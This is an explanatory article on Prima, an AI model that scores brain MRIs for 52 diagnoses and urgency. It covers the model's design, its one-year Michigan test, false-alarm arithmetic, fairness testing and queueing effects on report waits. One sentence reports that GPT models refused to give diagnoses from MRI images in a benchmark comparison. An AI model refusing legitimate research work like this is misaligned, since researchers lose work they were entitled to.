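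Prima's priority score could help with the second problem by moving an urgent weekend scan up the list, but other patients would wait longer unless each scan also took less time to read.

In the 2024 ACR Bulletin article that Lyu and colleagues cite on rising demand, Elizabeth Rula of the Neiman Institute says that training more radiologists is neither a quick fix nor a long-term solution to the shortage, and she emphasizes unnecessary imaging. She contrasts using AI to fill the gap with directly addressing "unsustainable imaging growth". Her article therefore supports the Prima team's description of the problem more than it supports their remedy.

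### Burnout and mistakes

According to the Prima paper's abstract, rising demand for MRI is "intensifying physician burnout". For this claim, Lyu and colleagues rely on Rula's article and Chen and Lexa's 2017 survey of neuroradiologists. The survey is relevant because it covers the right specialists and included questions on both workload and burnout. But its title describes it as a baseline, and it was published five years before the national jump in turnaround times. A single survey also cannot separate the effect of MRI volume from that of night shifts, paperwork or staffing.

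More recent British evidence also suggests burnout but doesn't establish its cause. In the 2025 census, 98% of department heads said they were concerned about morale, stress and burnout among their staff, but this doesn't show how many radiologists are burned out. The health service's staff survey found that 30% of medical and dental staff often feel burned out because of their work, but that figure covers every specialty.

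Lyu and colleagues also link heavy workloads to diagnostic errors. Their most direct support is a 2010 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, in which radiologists detected less and focused their eyes less accurately after a long workday. They also cite two studies by Ivanovic and colleagues on errors by neuroradiologists at academic hospitals. Two more papers in the same group of citations are weak support for a claim about overwork because they test AI software, one on head CT and the other on chest X-rays.

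Ivanovic and colleagues also published a 2023 study of how the number of scans per shift affects errors in neuroradiology. This study is the closest match to the Prima team's argument, but the team cites it only for the statement that expert neuroradiologists are over 94% accurate. Even a strong link between busy shifts and errors would not by itself show that workload causes errors, because busy shifts may also bring sicker patients and more interruptions. A trial that varied the workload while keeping the cases the same would be more convincing.

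Small changes in accuracy would still matter at this scale. If neuroradiologists made a mistake in 5% of studies, Michigan's test year of 29,435 studies would contain about 1,470 mistakes. If fatigue raised the rate to 6%, there would be nearly 300 more, though many would have no effect on treatment.

Evidence that late reports harm patients is mostly indirect. In the British census, 79% of department heads knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. The census also cites a review which found that each month's delay in cancer treatment can raise the risk of death by around 10% in some settings. A report that misses England's four-week target could contribute to a month's delay in treatment, but the average four-hour increase in turnaround time for American outpatients could not. The Neiman researchers call for studies of how longer turnaround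 times affect patients.

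## How Prima turns an MRI study into diagnoses and an urgency score

Prima heavily compresses the images in a study, combines all the sequences into one long list of numbers, and passes that list to small classifiers that produce the scores. Lyu and colleagues describe these steps in their preprint. Its sample report describes a headache patient whose scan showed a 3 by 4 centimeter mass, and this section uses that case as an example.

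### Compressing the images

An average Michigan study contains about 25 sequences. The software first gives them all the same orientation, resizes each slice to 256 by 256 pixels and makes the slices at least 4 millimeters thick. It then cuts each sequence into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, four slices deep. A sequence with 40 slices after resizing would yield 8 × 8 × 10 = 640 blocks.

Each block holds 4,096 brightness values. A neural network called an encoder reduces them to 256 numbers, which form the block's token. Lyu and colleagues trained the encoder together with a decoder, whose task is to rebuild the original block. A quantization step between the two replaces the encoder's output with the nearest of 8,192 patterns in a learned codebook, so the design is called a vector-quantized autoencoder. A limited number of patterns can be enough because patients share most of their anatomy and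 many lesions look alike.

The team trained this stage to rebuild blocks of the image, so it needs no diagnoses. They also randomly shuffled the blocks' axes so that the same piece of brain would get a similar token whether it was scanned from above, the front or the side. The rebuilt blocks closely resemble the originals but are not identical. A lesion much smaller than a block could lose detail here that no later stage can recover.

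The software then discards blocks of empty background. It attaches 33 numbers to each remaining token, 30 for the block's position and three for the plane of the scan.

### Combining the sequences

A transformer is a neural network that updates each token using information from all the others, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. Prima's sequence transformer has 15 layers and processes one sequence at a time. It also takes in the sequence's name, such as "Ax_T2_FLAIR", because the same brightness can mean different things in different sequences. Fluid, for example, is bright on a T2-weighted sequence but dark on a T1-weighted one. The transformer outputs a list of 1,024 numbers for each sequence.

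A smaller, four-layer study transformer combines the 25 lists with the name of the examination. It outputs a vector of 10,240 numbers that represents the whole study, and all of Prima's image-based scores depend on this vector.

Handling the sequences separately takes much less computing. Sequences in Michigan's training data average about 570 tokens each. For 25 sequences, each layer handles about 8 million pairs of tokens, compared with about 200 million if a single transformer took all the sequences at once. The two transformers together have about 57 million parameters, which is small for a modern AI model.

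### Learning from radiologists' reports

To build the training set, Lyu and colleagues searched Michigan's PACS for MRIs of the head, brain, face, eye sockets and neck through May 2023. The search found 279,908 studies. They removed 56,502 without a report, 1,744 with fewer than two usable sequences and 515 with corrupted data, which left 221,147.

The Michigan team trained Prima on summaries of the radiology reports. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, turned each report into a numbered list of the main abnormal findings and left out normal structures, sizes and comparisons with earlier scans. In the report on a 73-year-old man with lung cancer, for example, "stable metastatic deposit" became "metastatic deposit", followed by entries for age-related volume loss, damage to small blood vessels and cysts in the sinuses. The original wording could have let the model match scans to reports through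 clues such as the scanning protocol or a radiologist's favorite phrases, without learning much about disease.

A second language model, GPT-2, which the team had first trained on radiology reports, turns each summary into a vector. The image model and GPT-2 then learn together through a contrastive objective called CLIP, which OpenAI introduced for matching pictures with text. It pulls the vector for each study towards the vector for its own report and pushes it away from the other reports in the same batch. For study i, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

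loss(i) = −log [ exp(s × sim(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s × sim(i, j)) ]

Here sim(i, j) is the cosine similarity between study i and report j, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum covers every report in the batch, and s is a learned scale factor. The fraction is the correct report's share of the total.

Suppose a batch contains three studies, one showing a tumor, one a stroke and one a cyst, and s is 5. The middle columns of the table give hypothetical similarities.

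| | Tumor report | Stroke report | Cyst report | Share for own report | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor study | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 82% | 0.20 |
| Stroke study | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 67% | 0.41 |
| Cyst study | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33% | 1.10 |

For the tumor study, the three exponentials are exp(3) = 20.1, exp(1) = 2.7 and exp(0.5) = 1.6. The first makes up 82% of the total, so the loss is −log(0.82) = 0.20. The cyst study has the largest loss because it is closer to the tumor report than to its own. If training raised its similarity to the cyst report to 0.6 and lowered its similarity to the tumor report to 0.1, its loss would fall from 1.10 to 0.15.

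The average loss across the three studies is 0.57. Repeating the calculation from each report to the three studies gives 0.44, so the total loss for the batch is 1.01. The total would be 2.20 if the model gave every pair the same similarity, and it would approach zero if the model matched every study to its report perfectly.

Normal scans are a problem for this method because their summaries are nearly identical. If two of them land in the same batch, the objective penalizes the model for failing to tell them apart. About 40% of the training studies had no significant abnormality, so the team showed the model each abnormal study four times as often as each normal one, which cut the normal share to about 14%.

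Reports also limit what the model can learn, because a feature that radiologists rarely mention provides little signal. The laboratory dropped reports from this stage of training for Prima's successor, NeuroVFM (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*).

### The patient-discrimination term and the ablations

Lyu and colleagues added a second objective, called patient discrimination, which rewards the sequence transformer for giving similar vectors to sequences from the same study. All 25 sequences of the headache patient show the same brain and the same mass, so their vectors should have something in common. In a batch of three such studies, each sequence has 24 partners from its own study and 50 sequences from other patients. The loss falls as the partners' share of the total similarity rises. The full training loss is

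total loss = report-matching loss + 0.03 × patient-discrimination loss

If all 75 sequences looked equally similar, the extra term would add only about 0.03 to the 2.20 in the example above. Even so, the model reached a given level of report matching at least five times faster with the term. That speedup was a large practical gain because the final training run took about 50 days on eight graphics processors. Lyu and colleagues present the benefit as faster training rather than higher final accuracy.

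They also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the design and then retraining or retesting the model. The table gives the mean AUC across the 52 diagnoses when the model used images alone.

| Version of the model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Full design | 90.1% |
| No sequence names | 89.9% |
| No examination name | 89.3% |
| Full reports instead of summaries | 87.5% |
| One transformer for all sequences | 85.6% |
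| One transformer, without names, patient discrimination or random omissions | 84.1% |
| 3D convolutional network for each sequence | 79.4% |
| 2D convolutional network for each slice | 74.9% |

The two-level structure seems to matter most, followed by the summaries. Sequence names matter so little that a hospital that names sequences differently might lose little accuracy from that alone. The convolutional networks, an older type of image model, had to be small to fit in the processors' memory, so their low scores don't show that this type of network is unsuitable for MRI.

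### Diagnoses, urgency and referrals

After this training, the team froze the image model and, for each type of output, trained a small three-layer network on the vectors it produced. To get the correct answers for diagnosis, they used a keyword search to pick out the relevant reports, then had GPT-4 label each condition yes or no.

A patient can have more than one of the 52 diagnoses. The headache patient could get high scores for high-grade glioma, swelling and midline shift at once. Several items on the list are signs of earlier treatment, such as a catheter or the cavity left by an operation. Some serious conditions are missing, including clots in the veins that drain the brain. Prima might still flag a patient with such a clot if it had caused bleeding or swelling, but it has no score for the clot itself.

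A diagnostic score runs from 0 to 1 but is not the patient's probability of having the disease. To stop the classifier from ignoring rare conditions, the team weighted each positive case by the number of negative studies divided by the number of positive ones. Dandy-Walker malformation, a defect of the cerebellum, appears in 335 of the 221,147 training studies, so each case counts about 659 times as much as a study without it. In theory, a score of 0.5 for this condition then corresponds to a probability of about 0.15%, the same as the average patient's, and a score of 0.9 to about 1.3%. A hospital would therefore need to choose a separate cut-off for each diagnosis.

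The urgency classifier sorts studies into normal, medium and high urgency. It learned these levels from a table that assigns an urgency to each diagnosis, with a subdural hematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull) rated high and an arachnoid cyst lower. The table doesn't distinguish new findings from old ones, so the lung cancer patient's stable metastasis would get the same rating as a new one, although a radiologist would treat the new one as more urgent.

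Referral suggestions are also based on the diagnoses. Signs of multiple sclerosis, for instance, lead to a suggested referral to a neuroimmunology specialist. Fromson reports that Hollon said Prima can automatically alert the right provider. The model produces only scores, so an alert would also require a cut-off score and a connection to the hospital's messaging system.

### Adding the patient's history

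In the first version of the preprint, from February 2025, Lyu and colleagues used only images. They later added the patient's history and the reason for the scan. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracts this information, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small converts it into 1,536 numbers. The software joins these to the 10,240 from the images, and a new classifier uses all 11,776 to score the diagnoses. Mean AUC rose by two points. The urgency and referral classifiers, as Lyu and colleagues describe them, still use only the images, so a note about sudden weakness on one side would not move a scan up the worklist.

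According to the preprint's main text, the patient's history comes from the electronic medical record, but according to the methods section, GPT-4o-mini extracts it from the radiology report. That works for old scans, but a new scan has no report yet, so a hospital would have to take the history from the doctor's order, which may be shorter or less precise. Using the report also risks giving Prima the answer. For example, the lung cancer patient's history line already mentions "brain mets".

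### What Prima leaves out

Prima could give the headache patient a high score for a brain tumor, but it could not state that the mass measures 3 by 4 centimeters or describe where it lies. Prima does not write reports, so the radiologist would still have to dictate these details.

Prima also processes only one study at a time, although for a patient with a known tumor the main question is often whether it has grown. The GPT-3.5 summaries left out words such as "stable" and "progression", so the model got little training signal about change. Lyu and colleagues present before-and-after scores for three patients, including one whose slow-growing tumor became malignant after seven years. But a person can make this comparison only if Prima has processed both scans, and the scores may miss growth that doesn't change the diagnosis.

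The published version of Prima does not take video, and its text input is limited to names and the short clinical history. Fromson, however, says Prima can process "video, images and text in real time".

### Speed and the delays that remain

Prima processes a study in under three seconds, and it is faster in bulk. One graphics processor handled all 29,438 test studies in about 75 minutes, or over 6.5 per second. That is more than 10,000 slices per second, so the 75 minutes may not include compressing the images, which the team did in advance during training. Even at three seconds each, the roughly 80 brain MRIs that Michigan does per day would take four minutes.

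Lyu and colleagues call Prima's turnaround time negligible, but turnaround time is measured to the final report, and Prima produces a set of scores. Patients would still wait for an appointment and for the scan. The hospital's systems would have to send the images to Prima, and faster processing would not make a radiologist available sooner to open the study, interpret it and sign the report.

### Heat maps and their limits

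The team used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a general method, to show which parts of a scan influenced a score. The software removes a random selection of tokens from one sequence and runs Prima on the rest. It repeats this 3,000 times, then fits a simple linear formula that estimates how much each token raises or lowers the score. If the tumor score drops whenever a token is missing, that token gets a high weight and its block of the image gets a bright color.

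Lyu and colleagues checked the method on BraTS, a public collection of brain tumor scans in which experts have outlined the tumors. The most important block overlapped the tumor in 83% of cases, compared with 10% for a random block. At least one of the top three blocks did so in 98% of cases, compared with 28% by chance. The maps also changed with the diagnosis. In one child's scan, the blocks for medulloblastoma were at the back of the brain, where the tumor was, while those for enlarged ventricles were in the ventricles.

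These results suggest that Prima often relies on the diseased area rather than on an irrelevant feature of the image. They don't show that a diagnosis is correct, since Prima could rely on the right area and still misclassify an abscess as a tumor. The maps are also coarse. If a slice covers 24 centimeters, each block is 3 centimeters across and at least 1.6 centimeters deep, so the headache patient's mass might fill only a few blocks and a small metastasis would fill only part of one. Because LIME tests one sequence at a time, it can also fail to explain a diagnosis that depends on comparing two.

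Heat maps also take longer to produce than the scores. At the bulk rate, 3,000 runs on one sequence would take roughly 18 seconds, and all 25 sequences nearly eight minutes. A hospital might therefore produce maps only for flagged studies.

The team also used the maps to examine failures. Prima found a tumor of the hearing and balance nerve on an ordinary contrast scan but missed it on a specialized inner-ear sequence that was rare in the training data. It also performed poorly on scans that cover only part of the brain. In another patient, it detected bleeding around the brain on a contrast-enhanced T1-weighted sequence but struggled on a T2*-weighted one, where blood looks dark. Radiologists often rely on T2*-weighted images to find blood, so this weakness could matter in a short emergency examination with few other sequences.

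## What the one-year test at Michigan measured

Lyu and colleagues ran Prima on a full year of Michigan's brain MRIs and compared its scores with radiologists' reports. For most diagnoses, Prima usually gave higher scores to patients who had the condition than to those who did not. It is harder to tell from the results how many false alarms a hospital would get. The test also did not compare Prima's accuracy with that of radiologists.

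### Design of the test

The test covered brain MRIs done between 1 June 2023 and 30 May 2024. Lyu and colleagues count 29,431 studies in the published paper, slightly fewer than the "more than 30,000" in Fromson's article. Prima ran offline on stored images, so its output did not affect patients' care. The team calls some results prospective, meaning only that the scans were newer than the training data.

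According to the preprint, Lyu and colleagues included every patient "without exclusion", but they also applied the filters that had removed 21% of the studies found for the training set, mostly because those studies had no report. The test set was still much closer to routine care than a hand-picked collection, but a live system would also have to handle incomplete or damaged studies.

The team calculated that it needed at least 22,338 studies to test how well Prima tells normal scans from abnormal ones. That total does not guarantee enough cases of each diagnosis. For example, if Dandy-Walker malformation was as rare in the test year as in the training set, there would be only about 45 cases, too few for a precise AUC.

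The test did not compare Prima with radiologists reading the same scans. Lyu and colleagues cite an accuracy of over 94% for expert neuroradiologists, but that figure cannot be compared with Prima's 92.0%, which is an AUC.

### Results by diagnosis

Prima's mean AUC was 92.0% when it had the patient's history and 90.1% from images alone. The scores ranged from 78.3% for arachnoid cysts, which are usually harmless, to 99.7% for high-grade gliomas, a group of aggressive brain tumors.

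The mean gives every diagnosis the same weight, so a rare malformation counts as much as a brain hemorrhage. The preprint also gives averages for 15 categories. They appear to come from the version that used only images, because their overall average is just under 90%.

| Category | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Developmental abnormalities | 96.7% |
| Inflammatory disease | 95.2% |
| Childhood tumors | 95.0% |
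| Spine | 94.3% |
| Signs of surgery | 93.5% |
| Adult tumors | 92.3% |
| Enlarged ventricles | 90.6% |
| Structural changes | 89.0% |
| Pituitary region | 88.9% |
| Stroke and other ischemic disease | 88.5% |
| Hemorrhage | 87.7% |
| Trauma | 86.6% |
| Blood vessel malformations | 85.3% |
| Infection | 85.0% |
| Cysts | 77.5% |

Prima scored below its overall mean on hemorrhage, stroke, trauma and infection, categories that include many of the conditions that most need a fast reading. It therefore seems weaker on some of the cases where an urgent flag would be most useful. The stroke category also includes chronic small-vessel disease, which is rarely urgent, so its average may not reflect how well Prima finds new strokes.

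In another experiment, the team removed either the T1-weighted or the T2-weighted sequences before running the model. Without T2-weighted images, the AUC fell most for viral encephalitis, colloid cysts and large strokes. Without T1-weighted images, it fell most for low pressure inside the skull, meningiomas and pituitary tumors. Radiologists rely on the same sequences for many of these conditions, so this is some evidence that Prima uses sensible features. The largest drops were only about three percentage points, which suggests that Prima can often work well with a sequence missing.

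The preprint's error analysis covers selected cases and does not count how often each type of error occurs, which a hospital would need to know. Besides the failures on unusual sequences and partial scans, it describes a patient with a severe head injury whose diffusion images alternated with a second type of image in the same sequence. Prima had trouble locating the areas of stroke in this case.

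### Where the 97.5% figure comes from

The publicized "up to 97.5% accuracy" almost certainly comes from a separate test on public datasets. Lyu and colleagues ran Prima on four collections of scans and reported its true positive rate, or sensitivity.

| Public dataset | Condition | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Glioma | 97.5% |
| Acute stroke dataset | Stroke | 89.8% |
| NYUMets | Brain metastasis | 88.3% |
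| UCSFMets | Brain metastasis | 81.7% |

The 97.5% is the share of glioma patients in one dataset whose tumor Prima detected. Unlike the 92.0% mean AUC, which covers 52 diseases, it covers only one, comes from other institutions' scans, and depends on a particular cut-off. It also does not count false alarms, so software that flagged every scan as a glioma would score 100%.

These results are still useful because they come from outside Michigan. At the University of California, San Francisco, Prima scored 81.7% for metastases, which means it missed almost one patient in five, possibly because its compression step loses small lesions.

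Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, ran a test that did include healthy people in *Towards Scalable Language-Image Pre-training for 3D Medical Imaging*. They retrained Prima with its original training method and tested it on 18,343 public studies. The test was zero-shot, meaning that the model matched each scan to a short phrase such as "This MRI study shows: glioma" instead of using classifiers trained for each diagnosis. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each group so that a large group doesn't dominate the result.

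Prima averaged 75.9% at telling patients with a given disease from healthy people, where guessing would score 50%. At classifying people as healthy or as having a stroke, glioma, meningioma or metastasis, it scored 31.6%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The laboratory's newer model, HLIP, scored 84.5% and 63.9% on the same tasks.

This comparison probably understates what Prima can do. On Michigan's own scans, Prima's mean AUC was only 75.7% with the zero-shot method, compared with 90.1% with its trained classifiers. Zhao and colleagues also had an interest in showing that HLIP was better. But their results are a reason not to assume that a high true positive rate on public scans comes with few false alarms.

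### How many alerts would be false

Suppose 2% of patients have a certain condition and Prima detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and Prima flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who do not. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 15.5%.

Even this example may be too favorable. If the scores of patients with and without a condition follow two bell curves of equal width, then the AUC determines the specificity at any chosen sensitivity:

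specificity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(sensitivity))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the mean into a proportion, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an AUC of 92% and a sensitivity of 90%, the specificity is Φ(1.99 − 1.28) = Φ(0.71), or 76%. A model would need an AUC of about 96.5% to have both 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

The table compares three cases, each with 1,000 studies, 20 patients who have the condition and a sensitivity of 90%.

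| Assumption | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity set at 90% | 90% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| AUC of 92.0%, Prima's overall mean | 76% | 18 | about 235 | 7% |
| AUC of 87.7%, Prima's mean for hemorrhage | 64% | 18 | about 350 | 5% |

Prima's real scores may not follow bell curves, so the last two rows are only rough estimates.

False flags also add up across 52 diagnoses. If every diagnosis had a specificity of 90%, a scan with none of the 52 conditions would produce an average of 5.2 false flags. A hospital would therefore probably turn on alerts for only a few urgent conditions, or set much stricter cut-offs.

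The harm done by a false alert depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. In the first case, moving the 116 flagged studies to the front of the worklist would mean reading 98 of them earlier than necessary, which might be acceptable. Only 2 of the 884 unflagged studies would show the condition. But if each alert paged a neurosurgeon, the surgeons would get 98 unnecessary pages for every 18 useful ones and would probably start ignoring them.

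Lyu and colleagues also describe Prima as well calibrated, which normally means that about 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 have the condition. But they compared the scores with balanced accuracy, which treats patients with and without the condition as equally common, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% risk.

### Urgency and referral scores

Prima's priority scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the three urgency levels, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The scores therefore account for about half of the variation in urgency (0.69 squared is 0.48). The team found that Prima's least common error was confusing normal studies with high-urgency ones. That is reassuring, but the correlation does not measure how many urgent patients would end up at the back of the queue.

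The correct answers came from the same fixed table that the team had used for training, so the test measured how well Prima reproduced the table. A radiologist might disagree with the table. For example, a clot in the brain's draining veins is not among the 52 diagnoses, so if Prima gave a high priority to a patient with only that finding, the test would count it as a mistake.

The test of referral suggestions had the same limitation, because the correct answers again came from a fixed table. Prima's mean AUC was 85.1% across six types of neurosurgical referral and 89.1% across nine types of neurological referral. But a patient with long-standing multiple sclerosis may already have a neurologist and need no referral, even if the table lists one.

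The laboratory used a better reference to test NeuroVFM, Prima's successor. Kondepudi and colleagues selected 300 CT and MRI studies and asked clinical experts whether the urgency level resulting from each report was right. The experts did not know which model had produced each report. A similar test of Prima would show whether clinicians agree with its priorities.

### The models Prima beat

The claim that Prima outperformed "state-of-the-art" models is weaker than it sounds because most of those models date from 2021 to 2023 and were already old when the team posted its first preprint in February 2025. The comparison included OpenAI's original CLIP models and medical models such as BiomedCLIP and Med-Flamingo. OpenAI's GPT models were left out because they returned refusals instead of diagnoses when given MRI images.

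In the zero-shot comparison, Prima had a mean AUC of 75.7%, while the older CLIP-type models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing. To help the older models, the team had an expert choose the most useful sequence for each diagnosis and reported the best result from several prompts. But these models work with two-dimensional images and had little or no training on complete MRI studies, so beating them was not a demanding test.

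In a second, fairer comparison, the team used five of the older models to convert Michigan's scans into numbers, averaged the numbers across all slices, and trained the same type of classifier that Prima uses. The older models reached mean AUCs of 85.6% to 88.0%, compared with 90.1% for Prima. Prima's design therefore added only about two points over the best alternative. Most of the performance seems to come from the more than 220,000 labeled studies, which is encouraging for other large hospital systems that want to build a similar model.

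The laboratory has since compared its later models with newer general models. Kondepudi and colleagues found errors in the key findings of about 10% of NeuroVFM's reports and 20% of GPT-5's. NeuroVFM achieved a mean AUC of 92.5% across 74 MRI diagnoses from images alone, over the same test year as Prima's. In the Neuro-VL paper, Zhao and colleagues report that their model beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points on questions about brain scans. These results suggest that specialized training still helps, but they do not show how Prima would compare with a current general model.

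### Labels taken from reports

The team graded Prima against labels that GPT-4 had extracted from the radiologists' reports after a keyword search. A neuroradiology expert checked about 100 reports for each of five conditions: stroke, brain abscess, arachnoid cyst, meningioma and Chiari malformation, in which part of the cerebellum extends into the spinal canal. GPT-4's labels matched the expert's in 94% of cases, with a range of 93% to 96% across the five conditions.

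That is a good result, but it covers only five of the 52 diagnoses and relies on one expert. About half of the sampled reports described the condition in question. The share is far lower in routine care, so false labels would make up more of the apparent cases there. In the Chiari sample, GPT-4 wrongly labeled 6 of the 77 patients without the malformation as having it. The keyword search probably prevents many of these errors by ruling out reports that never mention the condition, but it can also miss cases that a radiologist described in unusual words.

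Label errors could raise or lower Prima's measured performance. Random errors would lower it, because the test would sometimes mark a correct answer as wrong. Consistent errors could raise it, because Prima learned from labels made by the same method and might repeat GPT-4's mistakes, which the test would mark as correct.

Even perfect labels would reflect only what the radiologist wrote. If Prima found a small aneurysm that the radiologist had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm, and if both missed it, as a correct negative. Radiologists may not mention small, harmless arachnoid cysts, which may partly explain Prima's low score for them.

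Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the problem by calling the labels a "silver standard", and they say that labeling so many studies by hand is not feasible. This is a good reason to use automatic labels in training, but a less convincing one for using them in the test, where a panel of experts could have reread a random sample of, say, 1,000 studies. Biopsy results or later scans could also have settled some disputed cases.

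### Patient history and repeat patients

The patient history apparently came from finished radiology reports, so it may have revealed some diagnoses. This could have inflated the average only slightly, because adding the history raised it by just two points. Some of that gain was surely legitimate, since radiologists also read the history before interpreting a scan. The effect could be larger for particular diagnoses, such as metastases. The 90.1% from images alone is therefore the safer figure to quote.

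A patient's history can also mislead a model, and Lyu and colleagues do not report testing Prima with incorrect information. Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL this way on 246 scans showing either a glioma or a stroke. When the clinical background fitted the true diagnosis, Neuro-VL gave a compatible interpretation in 98% to 99% of cases. When the background pointed to something else, its success rate fell to between 87% and 96%, depending on the type of background. GPT-5.4 fell further, to between 70% and 86%. Prima uses history differently, so it might be more or less vulnerable.

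Prima's scores may also be inflated if some people appear in both the training and test sets. Lyu and colleagues separated the two sets by date and do not mention removing patients who had earlier scans. Someone with a brain tumor may have a scan every few months for years. If Prima was trained on a 2022 scan showing a surgical cavity, recognizing the same brain in a 2024 scan would help it give the right answer. Its training also rewarded it for finding what one patient's sequences had in common, which might make such recognition easier.

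Nobody has shown that this happened. For Neuro-VL, Zhao and colleagues avoided the risk by not training on any scans from patients who appeared in both periods. The Prima team could estimate any effect by recalculating the results for patients whose first Michigan scan came after May 2023. That would still be a test within one health system, with many of the same scanners and radiologists, so it could not replace a test at other hospitals.

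### What the fairness test can detect

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether Prima missed more diagnoses in some groups of patients than in others. They compared groups by home region, local population, day of the scan, sex, age, race and insurance, as well as by scanner manufacturer and radiologist. For each group, they calculated

gap = true positive rate in the group − true positive rate in the whole test population

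A gap of −0.05 would mean that Prima found 5 fewer cases per 100 in that group. To estimate the gap, the team randomly drew 200 patients from the group and 200 with matching diagnoses from the whole population. They drew with replacement, so the same patient could be picked more than once. They repeated the process 20 times and then tested whether the group's rates were lower.

The team found no statistically significant shortfall in almost every group, and the AUC for most groups was between 90% and 92%. The exception was people aged 34 to 61, for whom Prima missed significantly more diagnoses. The team suggests this is because people in this age group have a wider variety of conditions. But matching the diagnoses should have removed at least part of that effect, so the cause remains unclear.

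If Prima detects 85% of cases and each patient contributes one case, the detection rate in a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Repeating the draw 20 times averages out much of this noise, so by this rough calculation the test could probably detect a consistent gap of around three points between groups. However, repeated draws do not add new patients, so the estimated rate for a small group remains uncertain however many times the team resamples it. With enough draws, even a trivial gap would also become statistically significant.

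Combining diagnoses can hide larger differences. Suppose strokes make up 10% of the cases in a group and Prima's detection rate for strokes is 20 points lower in that group than in others. The overall gap would be two points, which the test could easily miss. The team examined tumors, strokes and childhood conditions separately and found little difference between men and women, but these analyses do not cover every combination of disease and group.

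The team also treated gaps below 10 percentage points as too small to matter clinically. That limit is generous for a dangerous condition, since a 9-point gap would mean 9 more missed cases per 100 patients.

Any bias in the radiologists' reports would also affect the test. If radiologists overlooked a disease more often in one group, the missed cases would not count as positives, and Prima could miss them too without lowering its score. The rural patients in the test had all reached Michigan's health system or one of its affiliates, so they may differ from patients at an independent rural hospital.

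Lyu and colleagues found that rural and weekend patients waited longer for reports, and they suggest that Prima could help reduce those delays. The fairness results are encouraging for that purpose, because a model that missed more disease in those patients could make their care worse.

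## Whether AI triage and draft reports shorten waits

Software can shorten the wait for an MRI report by changing the order in which radiologists read studies, or by helping them read each study faster. Reordering gets urgent patients their reports sooner but makes other patients wait longer, while faster reading shortens the wait for everyone. Hospitals have tried reordering mainly on CT scans, where it has saved the most time for patients whose scans showed dangerous findings but would otherwise have waited in a long routine queue. Studies of faster reading are mostly small, and many are about software that drafts reports, which Prima does not do.

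### A queue with one radiologist

Suppose a hospital always has one radiologist on duty, who can read 100 studies a day. On average, 95 studies arrive, of which 10 are urgent. A reading takes 14.4 minutes on average, but some are much longer, and studies arrive at random. A queue therefore forms even though the radiologist has time to spare. If the radiologist reads the studies in order of arrival, the mean wait before a reading starts is

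mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of studies the radiologist can read per day (100), λ is the number that arrive per day (95), and ρ is the share of the time the radiologist is busy (95/100 = 0.95). The mean wait is 0.95/(100 − 95) = 0.19 days, or about 4.6 hours.

Now suppose that software identifies all 10 urgent studies and moves them to the front. A new urgent study still has to wait for the radiologist to finish the current reading, which takes 0.95 × 14.4 = 13.7 minutes on average, and for any urgent studies that arrived earlier. Urgent studies use 10% of the radiologist's capacity, so the waits are

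urgent studies: 13.7 / (1 − 0.10) = 15 minutes

other studies: 13.7 / [(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.95)] = 304 minutes, or 5.1 hours

The mean wait across all 95 studies is still 4.6 hours, because the radiologist does the same work in a different order. Each day, triage cuts the combined wait of the 10 urgent patients by about 43 hours and adds the same amount to that of the other 85, or about half an hour each. Most hospitals would gladly accept that delay to have urgent scans read sooner.

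Faster reading, by contrast, would shorten the wait for everyone. If each reading took 5% (43 seconds) less time, the radiologist could read 105 studies a day. The gap between capacity and arrivals would roughly double, from 5 studies a day to 10, and the mean wait would fall to 2.1 hours.

Real triage software makes mistakes, so the table adds two imperfect versions that each catch 90% of urgent studies. The last row uses 64% specificity, the rough estimate for a model with Prima's average AUC for hemorrhage.

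| Triage | Flagged studies | Unflagged studies | Average for urgent studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Perfect | 15 minutes | 5.1 hours | 15 minutes |
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 17 minutes | 5.5 hours | 48 minutes |
| 90% sensitivity, 64% specificity | 23 minutes | 7.5 hours | 66 minutes |

In the last row, the software flags about 40 of the 95 studies, and flagged patients still wait only 23 minutes. The software misses one urgent patient in ten, and those patients wait 7.5 hours, compared with 4.6 hours without software. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes the same danger in a simulated chest X-ray worklist, where missed cases sink to the end, and tests a way to counteract it. A simple safeguard is to move any study up the list once it has waited a set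 time.

### What the FDA's queueing models predict

Researchers at the FDA have used this kind of mathematics to estimate how much time triage software saves. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) calculates the average wait of patients with the target disease, including those the software misses, with and without triage. Its models allow for emergencies that interrupt the radiologist, a second radiologist, and readings that take longer when the patient is ill. The researchers checked the equations against 200 simulations of about 2,000 patients each.

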